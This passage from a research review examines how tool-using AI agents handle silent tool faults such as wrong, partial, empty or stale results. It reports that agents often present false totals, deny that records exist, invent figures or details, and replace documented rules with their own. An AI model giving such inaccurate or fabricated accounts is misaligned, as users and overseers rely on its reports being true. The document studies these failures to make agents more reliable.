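| Kraishan | Finish a task in which one result was corrupted | Treating the result as a problem | 58.8%, against 26.8% with no fault |
| Yang and colleagues | Search the web and answer a question | The plausible wrong answer in the final answer | 68.0% |
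| Zhu and colleagues | Finish a task after a warning about faults | A suitable recovery from a silent fault | About 28% if it passed, 18% if it lasted |
| The SilentGuard paper | Count records with a tool that kept giving the same wrong number | Wrong answers | 74.0% |

The size and type of the error also matter. The search tests by Yang and colleagues show this best because they changed the wrong answer but kept the models and questions the same. Models adopted a plausible wrong answer more than five times as often as an unrelated one. ToolMaze's examples of silent faults include a negative stock count, which *RITE* would classify as an explicit failure because it is impossible.

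How plausible a wrong result seems depends on what the agent already knows. Agents in the search tests adopted wrong answers more often about facts that change quickly, and the calculator results show a similar pattern for hard sums. A model does not already know one shop's refunds, so tests built on general knowledge may understate the risk there. The tasks in the SilentGuard paper are closer to the shop's situation. They use made-up records, and the tool returns only a total, so an agent cannot inspect the records behind it. Seven models with published parameters gave a wrong count in 74.0 percent of faulty runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 70.2 percent. In another test by Yang and colleagues, agents used a second model's report to answer questions about long documents, and the adoption rate reached 94.7 percent.

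Whether a model is asked to judge a result probably matters too. A short warning about the tool helped most models in the calculator test, but an instruction to check each result did not help the agents in the mid-task trials. Kraishan suggests this may be because the calculator models had only one output to judge, while an agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to carry out. In the calculator test, GPT-3.5 rejected most of the wrong outputs when asked whether they were correct, but used many of them when asked for an answer. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can reject a wrong sum without being able to solve it. Most agents in use are in the harder position of being asked only for an answer, as when the shop's owner asks for a total but not whether the list is complete.

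## Noticing a wrong value and repairing it

Suppose the shop's short refund list came from a temporary fault. The agent could still reach the correct total of $5,000, but it would have to suspect the list of 100, call `list_refunds` again, receive the full list, and use that list in its answer. A wrong total shows only that the agent failed at one of these four steps. An agent that never doubts the list needs a different fix from one that fetches the full list and then ignores it.

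The most detailed evidence on these steps comes from *RITE*, an online-shopping test that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent published in October 2026.

### One history, three versions

The researchers chose nine workflows that a company already used. Each was a fixed sequence of tool calls that people had written for one business task, such as recommending a product to a viewer or summarising a live sales broadcast. The researchers ran the workflows on inputs from real usage logs and recorded every step. They then picked 167 points at which a tool had produced a value that a later step used. For each point, they wrote a question whose correct answer depended on that value.

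Each point has the three matching versions described earlier, with the correct value, a silent error or an explicit failure. In the researchers' example of a silent error, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The correct label for this user is "local sports", but the silent error gives "blockchain".

The 167 points each had three versions, which made 501 starting positions. Each of ten models received the question and the recorded history, and could then call tools freely for up to 25 steps before it answered. The researchers replayed the tool's original reply to each call, or sent the call to the live tool if no recording matched. An agent that repeated the call that had produced the wrong value, with the original inputs, therefore got the correct one.

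A language model, GLM-5, judged whether each final answer succeeded. An answer passed if it resolved the question and evidence supported every important claim in it. An agent counted as noticing an error only if its reasoning identified something wrong and it then acted on that, for example by calling the tool again or consulting another one. This is stricter than Kraishan's measure, where voicing a doubt was enough. It also merges the first step of a repair with the start of the second, because an agent that wrote "this looks odd" and carried on counts as not noticing.

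### What silence cost

| Version of the history | Success, lowest to highest model | Average success | Noticing, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 71.6–82.7% | About 79% | Not applicable |
| Explicit failure | 50.7–56.4% | 54% | 46.8–59.4% |
| Silent error | 27.7–40.3% | 33% | 20.8–33.6% |

Agents' success rates fell by about 46 points on average when a tool silently returned a wrong value. They fell by more than half that much even when the failure was explicit, and the lack of a warning accounted for the other 21 points or so.

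High success with correct values did not protect a model from silent errors. GPT-5.5 had the lowest success rate with correct values, 71.6 percent, but the second highest with silent errors, 36.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate with silent errors, and it succeeded only 8.9 percentage points more often when the failure was explicit, compared with 18.5 to 26.5 points for the other nine models.

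### From a doubt to a second call

The ten models produced 1,575 usable runs with a silent error. Few of those runs got far towards a repair:

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs with a silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | About 380 | 24% |
| Called the source of the value again | 147 | 9% |
| Got the correct value from that call | 87 | 6% |

Nearly all of the second calls came from agents that had noticed the error. Among agents that noticed, those that called the source again succeeded 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.7 percent for those that didn't. The fair comparison for the 65.5 percent is the 79 percent success rate of agents that had correct values from the start.

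The difference between 65.5 and 38.7 percent does not prove that a second call adds 27 points, because the agents decided when to make one and may have done so mainly for errors that were easy to trace. Comparing models gives only weak evidence that second calls help. GLM-5.2 called the source again in 7.1 percent of runs and kept the smallest share of its normal success, but across the eight open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the link between calling again and keeping more of their normal success could be due to chance.

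Second calls failed to return the correct value more often than the design would suggest. In 60 of the 147 runs, the latest reply matched neither the correct value nor the wrong one. The researchers don't explain each case, but an agent that changed the inputs could have reached the live tool, whose data may have changed since the recording. Retrying more than once made little difference, since 85 of the 87 agents that got the correct value got it on the first retry.

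Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, also found that agents often failed to make a second call, though with a different kind of fault. Gurram let the agent write its first tool call, then swapped one input before the call ran, so that a request for London's weather might return Manchester's. An ordinary program, not a model, scored the answers. In 516 pairs of runs, the agent answered correctly without the swap. It answered wrongly with the swap in 286 of those pairs, and in 157 of the 286 it never repeated the call with the correct input. The models were mostly older, and their instructions did not list the inputs that each tool accepted, so newer agents may do better.

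### Correct answers without a repair

In *RITE*, agents succeeded in 33 percent of runs with a silent error, but got the correct value from its source in only 6 percent. Even if all of those 6 percent succeeded, more than four in five successes must have happened some other way. Calculated from the averages, the success rate of agents that noticed nothing was still roughly 28 percent.

Harmless errors explain little of this remaining success. When the researchers dropped the 21 points at which the wrong value would not have changed the business conclusion, agents kept 40.8 percent of their normal success, compared with 41.6 percent when those points were included. Some agents probably found the right information elsewhere, in the question or in another tool's result.

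In other settings, agents also recover without any visible sign of having noticed. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that agents made themselves while using websites and desktop programs, such as typing an airport code into the browser's address bar. The agents corrected 725 of 1,403 such errors, and in 172 of the 725 they never showed that they had recognised the mistake. When they did show it, they usually recognised the error within about a step, but the time they took to correct it was longer and varied much more. These mistakes are often visible on the screen, so they were easier to recover from than a wrong value from a database would be.

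*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* ran a similar test on general-knowledge questions that require several facts, and agents did far better than in the shopping test. The researchers took runs that had reached the correct answer, corrupted one important tool result, and let the agent continue with working tools. Agents reached the correct answer in 87.5 percent of the judged runs, and in 54.8 percent they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong.

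The two results are compatible if recovery depends on how many ways there are to find a fact. A well-known fact may turn up again in the next search, but information about one user's viewing habits is less likely to.

Noticing a fault also does not guarantee recovery. In Kraishan's trials, agents that treated a faulty result as a problem were somewhat more likely to recover from the same kind of fault, but the link weakened once he allowed for differences between models. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, found that a warning about a suspect result helped agents finish more tasks only if it also listed tools they could turn to.

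### Losing a correction

An agent that has the correct value can still fail to use it. When *RITE* told three models to check each result before using it, the rates at which they noticed wrong values and made second calls rose more than their success rate. *RITE* also examines failed runs in which a second call had returned usable evidence. It describes three ways agents went wrong but doesn't report how common each one was.

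In what the researchers call reasoning overwrite, the agent uses the corrected evidence for a while and then replaces it with a rule of its own. Their example is a run by Qwen3.6-35B, which had to find the last viewer comment in the opening stage of a live broadcast and judge its sentiment. The question gave the correct start and end times, but in the recorded history both were 140 seconds too late. The next tool rejected the request, but only because the broadcast's identifier was missing. While fixing that, the agent rebuilt the request with the times from the question, which corrected the interval. It then fetched the right comments, including one from the final second.

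Later, a tool that divides a broadcast into stages returned nothing. The agent assumed that the opening stage lasted ten minutes and reported a comment from 66 seconds into the interval as the last one. The interval was an hour long, so the agent had some reason to doubt that all of it was an opening stage, but it had no evidence for ten minutes.

Lossy selection happens when the agent changes the recovered information while choosing from it. One agent had to pick a single topic from several groups of related topics, but it merged two of the groups after fetching them correctly. Another agent replaced the topic it had fetched with a plausible rewording that the evidence did not support.

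In unsupported synthesis, the agent puts the corrected value in its answer but adds claims that have no basis. Some agents used the right interest labels for a user but invented details about how long the user had watched or how they had interacted. This pattern has less to do with tool faults than the other two, because an agent can also invent details when all the values it was given are correct. It may account for some of the 21 percent of runs that failed with nothing wrong in the history.

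Agents also leave good evidence unused in other kinds of work. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, a 2026 study of agents that run experiments to diagnose a problem, found that agents usually came across the decisive evidence but often did not act on it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed attempts at tasks in which agents had to work out a project's true requirements. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a documented rule with one it had written itself and kept defending its own version. In another 21, a check the agent ran printed the violation, but the agent did not fix it in any of its four submissions.

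*When to Trust Tools?* found that models solving mathematics problems with code tended to trust their own reasoning over a conflicting tool result, even when the tool was right. This mistake and the opposite one, copying a broken calculator's answer, can both happen because the model has no reliable way to tell which of two conflicting values to trust.

### Which errors did the most harm

The damage in *RITE* varied greatly with the type of error. The last column below shows success with the silent error divided by success with the correct value.

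| What was wrong with the value | Points | Noticed | Success | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 17 | 9.9% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| Neighbouring category at the same level | 20 | 12.1% | 19.9% | 29.2% |
| Number moved to a neighbouring range | 32 | 34.2% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Similar wording with a different business meaning | 40 | 23.1% | 30.7% | 38.2% |
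| Wrong attribute of the right person or item | 35 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 56.2% |
| Similar but wrong person or item | 23 | 25.8% | 50.7% | 60.8% |

Wrong categories did the most harm and were the hardest to notice. The researchers suggest this is because an agent can check a number or an identifier against the tool's own record, but can spot a wrong category only by comparing it with other facts about the user.

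One of their examples shows how little those other facts may help. GLM-5.2 had to decide whether a user was more interested in finance or pets. The user had spent a long time on an article about stocks, but the history listed it under "Pet" and "Cat". The question mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a Chinese battery maker. The agent looked up the user's short videos and found comedy, daily life and public speaking. None were about pets, but the agent took the lack of finance videos as confirmation that the user liked pets, and it recommended cat litter and canned cat food.

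Agents noticed wrong numbers most often, yet they rarely succeeded with them. This is odd, because about a third of the wrong numbers would not have changed the business conclusion. Part of the reason may be that the judge checks each important claim, so it could fail an answer that reaches the right recommendation but quotes the wrong figure.

Agents noticed errors more often near the start of a workflow than later, but succeeded less often after early errors. At the 128 early points, they noticed 26.4 percent of errors and succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs. At the 26 middle points, they noticed 17.5 percent and succeeded in 38.4 percent, and at the 13 late points they succeeded in 39.5 percent. The researchers attribute this to early errors standing out in a short history but doing more harm because more steps follow them. That is plausible, but only 39 points came later, and the researchers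 do not separate the effect of position from that of error type.

### How far to trust the figures

The success rates depend heavily on the judge. To check it, the researchers asked six university participants to assess 100 runs, with three people rating each run. The majority of raters passed 89 runs, while the judge passed 69. The judge was stricter in 22 of the 24 disagreements. According to the researchers, participants sometimes accepted answers that broadly addressed the task but were incomplete.

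Of the 100 runs, 37 contained a silent error. The participants failed only 11 runs in total, so they passed at least 26 of those 37, or 70 percent. The judge's average pass rate for runs with silent errors was 33 percent. The sample seems to have been easier than usual, since the judge passed 69 of its runs and its overall rates would predict about 53. Still, the finding that silent errors cut success by more than half holds only under a strict standard for a correct answer. The noticing rates are more reliable, because the participants' majority agreed with the researchers' label in 87 of the 100 runs.

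Judges can also err in the other direction, by missing wrong values. Gurram scored the same 1,085 pairs of runs with a program and with a panel of three language models. The swapped input raised the error rate by 22.0 points under the program's scoring but by only 2.5 under the panel's. The panel was given a description of each task but not the correct answer. The judge in *RITE* was given the correct evidence, so it is less likely to have missed wrong values in this way.

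All nine workflows come from one company's internal platform, and one of them supplies 52 of the 167 points. The agents also inherited a history that a fixed workflow had produced, and they might respond differently to results they had requested themselves. Other researchers cannot currently rerun the test because the code is awaiting an internal company review, which could keep it private.

The most important limitation for the shop is that each run contained only one wrong value, and calling the tool again with the same inputs was enough to correct it. The results therefore do not cover a server that caps every reply at 100 records.

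## Partial and empty results taken as complete

If the shop's server sends at most 100 records per reply, calling `list_refunds` again with the same inputs returns the same 100 refunds. To get the other 100, the agent must request the next page, which it is unlikely to do unless it knows there is one. If it doesn't request that page, its answer stays at $2,500.

A partial result contains real data, but not all of it. An empty result contains no data, and it needs separate treatment because "no records" is sometimes the correct answer.

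### How part of a result goes missing

Many servers split long lists into pages to limit the load from a single request. A page limit causes a silent fault when the reply doesn't indicate that more records exist. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* includes page caps of this kind in its measurements of 15 real APIs.

Search tools often cap the number of hits they return. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes a research assistant for a New York historical archive of 17,807 documents. Its date search fetched at most 20 documents, and the output began "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 matches for the year 1920. The keyword search had a similar defect, because the code that wrote the output could count only the documents it had received. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that if a lookup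 stops at the first match, a unique record looks the same as one of several. Only a count or a full list can show that a record is unique.

Other limits restrict how much of a text a tool reads. The archive's tool for searching inside a document scanned only the first 1,000,000 characters of each field, but when it found nothing its output still read "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents had longer transcripts, and in seven of them at least one word first appeared after the cut-off, so a search for that word would wrongly find nothing.

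A result can also be short because part of a database is unavailable. Large databases are often divided into shards stored on different machines. Suppose the shop's refunds were spread evenly over four shards and one stopped responding. A service that answered from the other three would return 150 paid refunds, and the agent would report $3,750. A list of 150 is harder to recognize as incomplete than a list of exactly 100.

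Finally, the harness may pass on a summary instead of the full text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), written by the developers of one such agent, describes a summariser that typically reduces each tool result to 50 to 200 characters. For a file, the summary gives only the number of lines and characters. When several agents share a job, the summary may be missing altogether. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied a system in which 98 of 554 worker agents passed nothing to the part that wrote the final verdict, where the missing reports looked the same as "nothing found".

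### What the model receives after a cut

Agent systems differ in how much the model can learn about a cut:

| System | What it cuts | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes (file search) | Matched lines over 500 characters | Shortened lines with no marker |
| langchain-core | Tool output over 500 characters | The beginning |
| smolagents | Tool output over 20,000 characters | The beginning and the end |
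| SWE-agent | Tool output over 100,000 characters | Shortened output with a marker |
| The terminal coding agent above | Tool output over 8,000 characters | A 500-character preview, the full size, and the path to a file with the rest |

Jeffries found the Hermes limit by having a coding agent audit the system's source code. The figures for langchain-core and smolagents come from a survey of seven agent frameworks by Sehgal and colleagues, who found that three of the seven didn't cut tool output at all.

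Truncation is rare in a single tool call but common over a whole task. *TurnCost* (2026) found truncation markers in under 1 percent of tool results (518 of 56,164) but in 367 of 600 runs.

A clear notice can stop agents from claiming that partial results are complete. Jeffries gave three models the same archive results with two different wordings. With the original wording, 62 percent of answers claimed that the list was complete or gave its length as the archive's total. When the text stated the true total and warned that the list was incomplete, none did. The models could not call more tools, so the test does not show whether they would have fetched the remaining documents. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites a finding by Petrova and colleagues that agents rarely request the rest of an over-long response. Even with a clear notice, the shop's agent could correctly report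 that the first 100 refunds come to $2,500 but not give the owner the full total.

Truncation can also be hard to detect afterwards. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tried to test whether a lower cap on tool output changed how coding agents performed. The logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so the researchers could not tell whether the cap had ever truncated one.

### Which part is lost

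Sehgal and colleagues measured what is lost when tool results are cut short, using an agent that looks for the cause of computer system faults in records of low-level Linux activity. The harness cut off any result longer than 6,000 characters at that limit. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the longest prompt filled less than 6 percent of the model's context window.

The slice always removed the end of the text, and the data fields came in a fixed order. Among calls with cut results, one list of containers (isolated environments for running programs) reached the model 99.3 percent of the time, while another reached it only 4.7 percent of the time. A fault that involved only the second list was therefore nearly invisible to the agent. Slicing JSON in the middle makes it invalid, which could have revealed the cuts, but the harness passed it on as ordinary text.

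The researchers then compared a repaired harness, which cuts between records, with one that had the original defect. The agent named the right culprit in 14 of 15 runs with the repair and 15 of 15 with the defect, but the defect raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. In these runs the culprit was the busiest process on the machine, so it also appeared in other results. The researchers also tried a real recording in which the culprit did not stand out. The agent found it in three of six runs with the repair and in none of five with the defect. The samples are small, but the results suggest that missing data does the most harm when the agent has no other way to find the answer. This would be true of the shop's agent if `list_refunds` is its only tool.

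### Three meanings of an empty result

Suppose `list_refunds` returns an empty list for March. At least three different situations could produce it:

| What happened | In the shop's case | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing exists | The shop paid no refunds in March | Answer $0 |
| Nothing matched this query | The agent asked for "paid", but the database uses the word "settled" | Search again without the status and see which words the records use |
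| The search did not run | The database was offline, and the tool's code turned the failure into an empty list | Try again, use another source, or answer that the figure is unavailable |

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes written contracts for business agents, would have the harness label each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If any piece is unresolved, the agent may only abstain or pass the decision to a person. An empty match counts as proof that nothing exists only if the contract says so, which depends on how much the source covers. Some tools search less than a reader of their output would assume. Jeffries found that in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent system, the tool for fetching attachments searched only recent messages and reported anything older as not found. OpenClaw's maintainers have since accepted his fix.

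Some harnesses replace an empty result with a short message. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example "(completed with no output)", which keeps the model from mistaking an empty result for a failure. This works for a command that prints nothing when it succeeds, such as one that copies a file, but it would be misleading for a search that had never run.

In *SilentProbe*, Li and colleagues tested what agents tell the user after an empty result. Twelve models searched live commercial databases for things like the number of engineers at US companies. Some search fields accepted only certain words, not all of them documented, so a reasonable word could return zero results with a success status. Of 192 runs, 94 ended on an empty result. In 41 percent of those 94, the agent told the user that no such records existed, and in 28 percent it said so without hedging. In 12 percent it made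 up a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers". In control runs where the search returned real data, the models did not deny that records existed.

Only 11 of the 94 agents tried another word, and none found one that worked. They tried synonyms, such as "security" and then "cybersecurity", when the accepted term was "it". Li and colleagues recommend repeating the query without the filter, which is an easy way to check whether the filter caused the empty result. The shop's agent would then get all 240 refunds dated March and know that zero was wrong, but it would still have to pick out the paid ones. One agent in the study dropped its filter, received more than 42 million records and went back to guessing words.

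The authors disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs the service they used to reach these databases. The agent tests that produced empty results used only one vendor's database, so the percentages may not hold for other vendors' databases.

### Searches that never come back empty

Many search tools return the closest passages they can find even when none of them answers the question, so a failed search looks like a successful one. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested this with 557 general-knowledge questions and a searchable copy of Wikipedia. For each question, they hid the articles that contained the answer, so the right response was "unknown" unless the model already knew the answer.

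With ordinary search results, most agents gave many wrong answers, and 65 percent of those wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. Chandradevan and colleagues then had the tool return an empty list whenever the answer was missing. On the simpler questions, this raised the share of "unknown" answers from 15 to 86 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose only from 16 to 25 percent, and to 34 percent when the tool also returned a message that it had found nothing reliable.

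Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, almost never answered "unknown", even with the explanation. They answered from memory instead and were right about 39 percent of the time. Memory is a reasonable fallback for facts about the world, but it would not help with the shop's refunds, which the model could not have learned in training.

### A visible gap and an invisible one

Agents may be fairly careful when the exact value they need is missing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single values, such as an account balance, from fictional business systems, then gave it unusable tool results. They called a response dishonest if it stated a value the result did not support or cited a made-up rule as the reason for not giving one.

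Responses were dishonest in 3.5 percent of cases when the result was cut off before the requested value, 8.1 percent when the result was empty, and 45.3 percent when the tool returned the placeholder "[REDACTED]". No responses were dishonest when the tool returned an explicit error. The researchers suggest that truncation did little harm because the value was visibly missing.

The shop's incomplete list is different because the agent can still calculate a total from it. An agent asked whether one particular order had been refunded might notice that the order wasn't listed, but an agent asked for the total isn't looking for any particular order, so it has no similar way to notice that some are missing.

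### RetryRealistic

The fullest evidence on this kind of partial data comes from RetryRealistic, a testbed that Kaynar and colleagues built from real files, databases and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks needs two to seven tool calls, and each has a known correct answer and another way to reach it if the main route fails.

The researchers tested two older Llama models (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each task three times with every type of fault that suited it, for 2,100 runs with a fault. A language model compared each final answer with the correct one and labeled it correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure. The honest failures include runs that produced no answer, so their number overstates how often agents openly admitted a problem.

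| Fault | If the agent tries again | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Degraded again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
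| Script stops with an error | Fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or page not found | Fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to fabricated answers more than twice as often as any other fault. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The researchers call this a fabrication, but the agent had added up real numbers and probably had not detected that half the rows were missing.

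Even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall (in 5.5 percent of its faulted runs), fabricated in 27.2 percent of runs with partial data. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, fault type did account for more of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, but only about 6 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the model.

The rate was probably higher than 38.3 percent among runs with damaged data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was applied, for instance when the tool had returned only one row. The fault also did not always remove records. In replies from the web server, it rescaled the numbers, which is closer to returning a wrong value than an incomplete list.

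Partial data and garbled output together affected 609 runs, and in 554 of them the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first sees it and builds on it. Repeating the call would have returned the same damaged data. The low number of repeats suggests that agents did not doubt the data, though an agent could also have had doubts and looked elsewhere.

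The paper also reports that agents which retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, against 20.7 percent for those that retried once or not at all. This is weaker evidence that retrying reduces fabrication than it seems, because the count covers only calls that visibly failed, and a call that returns partial data never visibly fails. Runs with partial data, the most misleading fault, therefore tended to fall in the low-retry group whether or not the agent trusted the data.

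### Same fault, different content

The nine faults differ in more than what the agent reads. For example, retrying may succeed when a database is locked but never when permission is denied. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they corrupted the same call in the same task, kept the fault's duration the same, and changed only the content of the reply. They used 27 tasks, the same four models and three runs of each.

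| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Models fabricated more than twice as often with partial data as with a denial, though the gap varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 percent of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while the smaller Llama model fabricated in 37 percent with partial data and 33 percent with a denial.

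When agents were refused the data, they mostly found the correct answer another way, and they admitted failure about as often as before. In the main experiment, by contrast, a denied permission led to honest failure in 78.1 percent of runs, probably because the real permission fault was much harder to work around. Agents got the right answer in only 6.6 percent of those runs. A refusal seems to help by sending the agent to look for another source, so the agent can recover only if it can reach one.

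The rates for empty results and denials were close here, and the gap between 19.8 and 16.0 percent could easily be chance. These rates look better than the 41 percent of false denials in *SilentProbe*, but the tasks were different. An agent told to total a file has reason to be suspicious if it finds nothing in it, while an agent that searches for a certain kind of person and finds none may not.

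### Does written reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues also reran the main experiment without letting the agents write out their reasoning before each action. Fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent of all runs with a fault, and from 38 to 52 percent of runs with partial data. It rose for every model and every type of fault. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5 percent, so honest failures must have fallen by about eight points.

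Kraishan's comparison of reasoning models with their siblings seems to point the other way, since the reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 points less often. But Kaynar and colleagues kept the same model and removed its written reasoning, while Kraishan compared separate models. He also told all of them to work step by step, so the siblings could reason in writing too.

They also measured different outcomes. Kraishan recorded the final state of the simulated services and what the agent said immediately after the faulty result. An agent that read a wrong number and repeated it to the user could still count as having recovered, because the number changed nothing in those services. His study therefore could not detect the false answers that RetryRealistic was built to count.

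The two studies agree that reasoning made no clear difference to how often agents completed the task correctly. The RetryRealistic result is more relevant to the shop because it measures false answers directly, including those based on partial data. It still doesn't show that a reasoning model would be safer than its non-reasoning counterpart. Testing that would require giving the same model partial data with its reasoning mode on and off, and recording whether it questioned the data and what it told the user.

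## Stale results

The shop's agent can also receive a list that is complete but out of date. Suppose `list_refunds` returns a copy of the list made on 28 March. By then the shop had paid 170 of the month's refunds, so the agent multiplies 170 by $25 and reports $4,250. The shop paid the other 30 in the last days of March, so the true figure is still $5,000.

A stale value was once right but is wrong for the time the task is about. Age alone doesn't make a value stale. A copy made after the end of March could be months old and still give the right total through March, while a share price can go stale within a minute.

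Values go stale in at least four ways, and a second call to the tool helps with only one of them:

| Kind of staleness | In the shop's case | What a second call returns |
|---|---|---|
| An old copy in a cache, which stores earlier replies so that programs need not ask the server again | The cache still holds the list from 28 March | The same 170 refunds, until the cache replaces its copy |
| A search index behind its source | The index that the tool searches dates from 28 March | The same 170 refunds, until the index catches up |
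| A dated record read as current | The agent takes a report headed "Refunds to 28 March" for the whole month | The same report with the same date |
| The agent's own earlier reading, after the world has changed | The agent fetched the list on 28 March and reuses it on 1 April | All 200 refunds |

The owner is told $4,250 in all four cases, but only the cache and the index cause silent tool faults in the strict sense. The date on a dated record is a warning, if the agent reads it. When an agent reuses its own earlier reading, the tool is not at fault, because its answer was correct when the agent asked.

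### How a cache decides that a copy is fresh

Web caches follow a rule in IETF's *HTTP Caching*, a standard from the body that publishes the internet's technical rules. A cache may reuse a copy without contacting the original server as long as

freshness lifetime > current age.

A cached reply's age is the time since the original server produced it or last confirmed that it was still valid, including any time spent in other caches. Its lifetime usually comes from the server, which can send a number of seconds (`max-age`) or an expiry date. If the server sends neither, the cache may estimate a lifetime, typically 10 percent of the time since the content last changed.

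Suppose the shop's server gives the refund list a lifetime of seven days, and the agent asks for the refunds four days after the cache stored its copy. The copy is still within its lifetime, so the cache sends the list of 170. With a lifetime of one day, the copy would have expired, and the cache would normally check with the server and get the new list. If the server had given no lifetime and the list had last changed ten hours before the cache copied it, the cache would estimate a lifetime of one hour.

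The rule is based only on elapsed time. A server sets a lifetime on the assumption that the content probably won't change much before it runs out, and the cache has no reason to check in the meantime. The standard therefore uses "stale" differently from this report. Under the standard, the four-day-old list is fresh even though it is wrong, and an expired copy of a list that never changed is stale even though it is right.

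An HTTP cache that cannot reach the server may send an expired copy of a response unless the server has forbidden this, so an outage that would otherwise have caused an explicit fault can cause a silent one. A cached response may include an `Age` field, which shows that the server did not produce or confirm the response for the current request. Under the HTTP caching standard, however, a missing `Age` field doesn't prove that the cache contacted the server. Even when the field is present, it won't reach the model if the tool's code passes on only the response body.

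### Why a stale value is hard to see

Like the short list, the old list contains only real refunds and gives an ordinary total. That total was correct four days earlier, so checks of form or plausibility won't reject it. Only a date or a newer source can show that it is out of date. *RITE* excludes stale values for this reason, so its success rates don't cover them.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault, including stale data. The software runs an agent on a task and records every tool result. It then runs the agent again, replaying the recorded results but changing exactly one. Any difference between the runs should come from that change, and when Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 of the scenarios, the agents passed and failed the same ones. To pass a stale-data scenario, an agent has to flag the doubt about the date.

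They tested five agent configurations built on four models, with the same fixed tool results for each. The table shows how many scenarios each one passed:

| Agent | Tool failures, such as timeouts (of 40) | Security faults, such as hidden instructions (of 40) | Silent data-quality faults (of 40) | Stale data alone (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 37 | 29 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calling | 40 | 37 | 19 | 5 |
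| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning between calls | 40 | 37 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 38 | 13 | 4 |

Every agent scored lowest on silent data-quality faults, which include stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty results. The agents did almost equally badly on stale data, whereas their scores on the other three types ranged from 9 to 24 out of 30. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them on those three types, did no better than most on stale data. Ten scenarios per agent are too few to rank the agents, but these results don't suggest that an agent that handles other faults well will also catch stale data.

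One scenario asked for India's current population. The software replaced the tool's real result, a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion, with 1.21 billion from the 2011 census. All five agents could see the year in a field of the result, but three overlooked it and gave the census figure as current. DeepSeek V4 Pro pointed out that the census was old and added a 2024 estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini gave the 2024 figure. Two of the three agents that failed were the same Gemini model in different harnesses, so three out of five overstates how common the failure was across models.

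Adding automatic retries to the Llama agent raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on stale data went from 4 to 3. As with partial data, the call doesn't fail, so nothing triggers a retry. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves, and most of the models are old. They ask readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

### Do agents notice that time has passed?

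An agent that fetched the refund list on 28 March could get the right total on 1 April if it took the four days into account and called the tool again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They wrote 76 scenarios, from regulations that hardly change to share prices that change in seconds, and generated 1,864 conversations from them. Each conversation ends with a question that the model could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again. The researchers made three versions of each, with a short, medium or long gap before that question.

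For each version, at least five people chose between a new tool call and a direct answer. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which these judges clearly agreed, then compared the judges' choices with those of 18 models. Each model's score is the average of how often it called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they didn't. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

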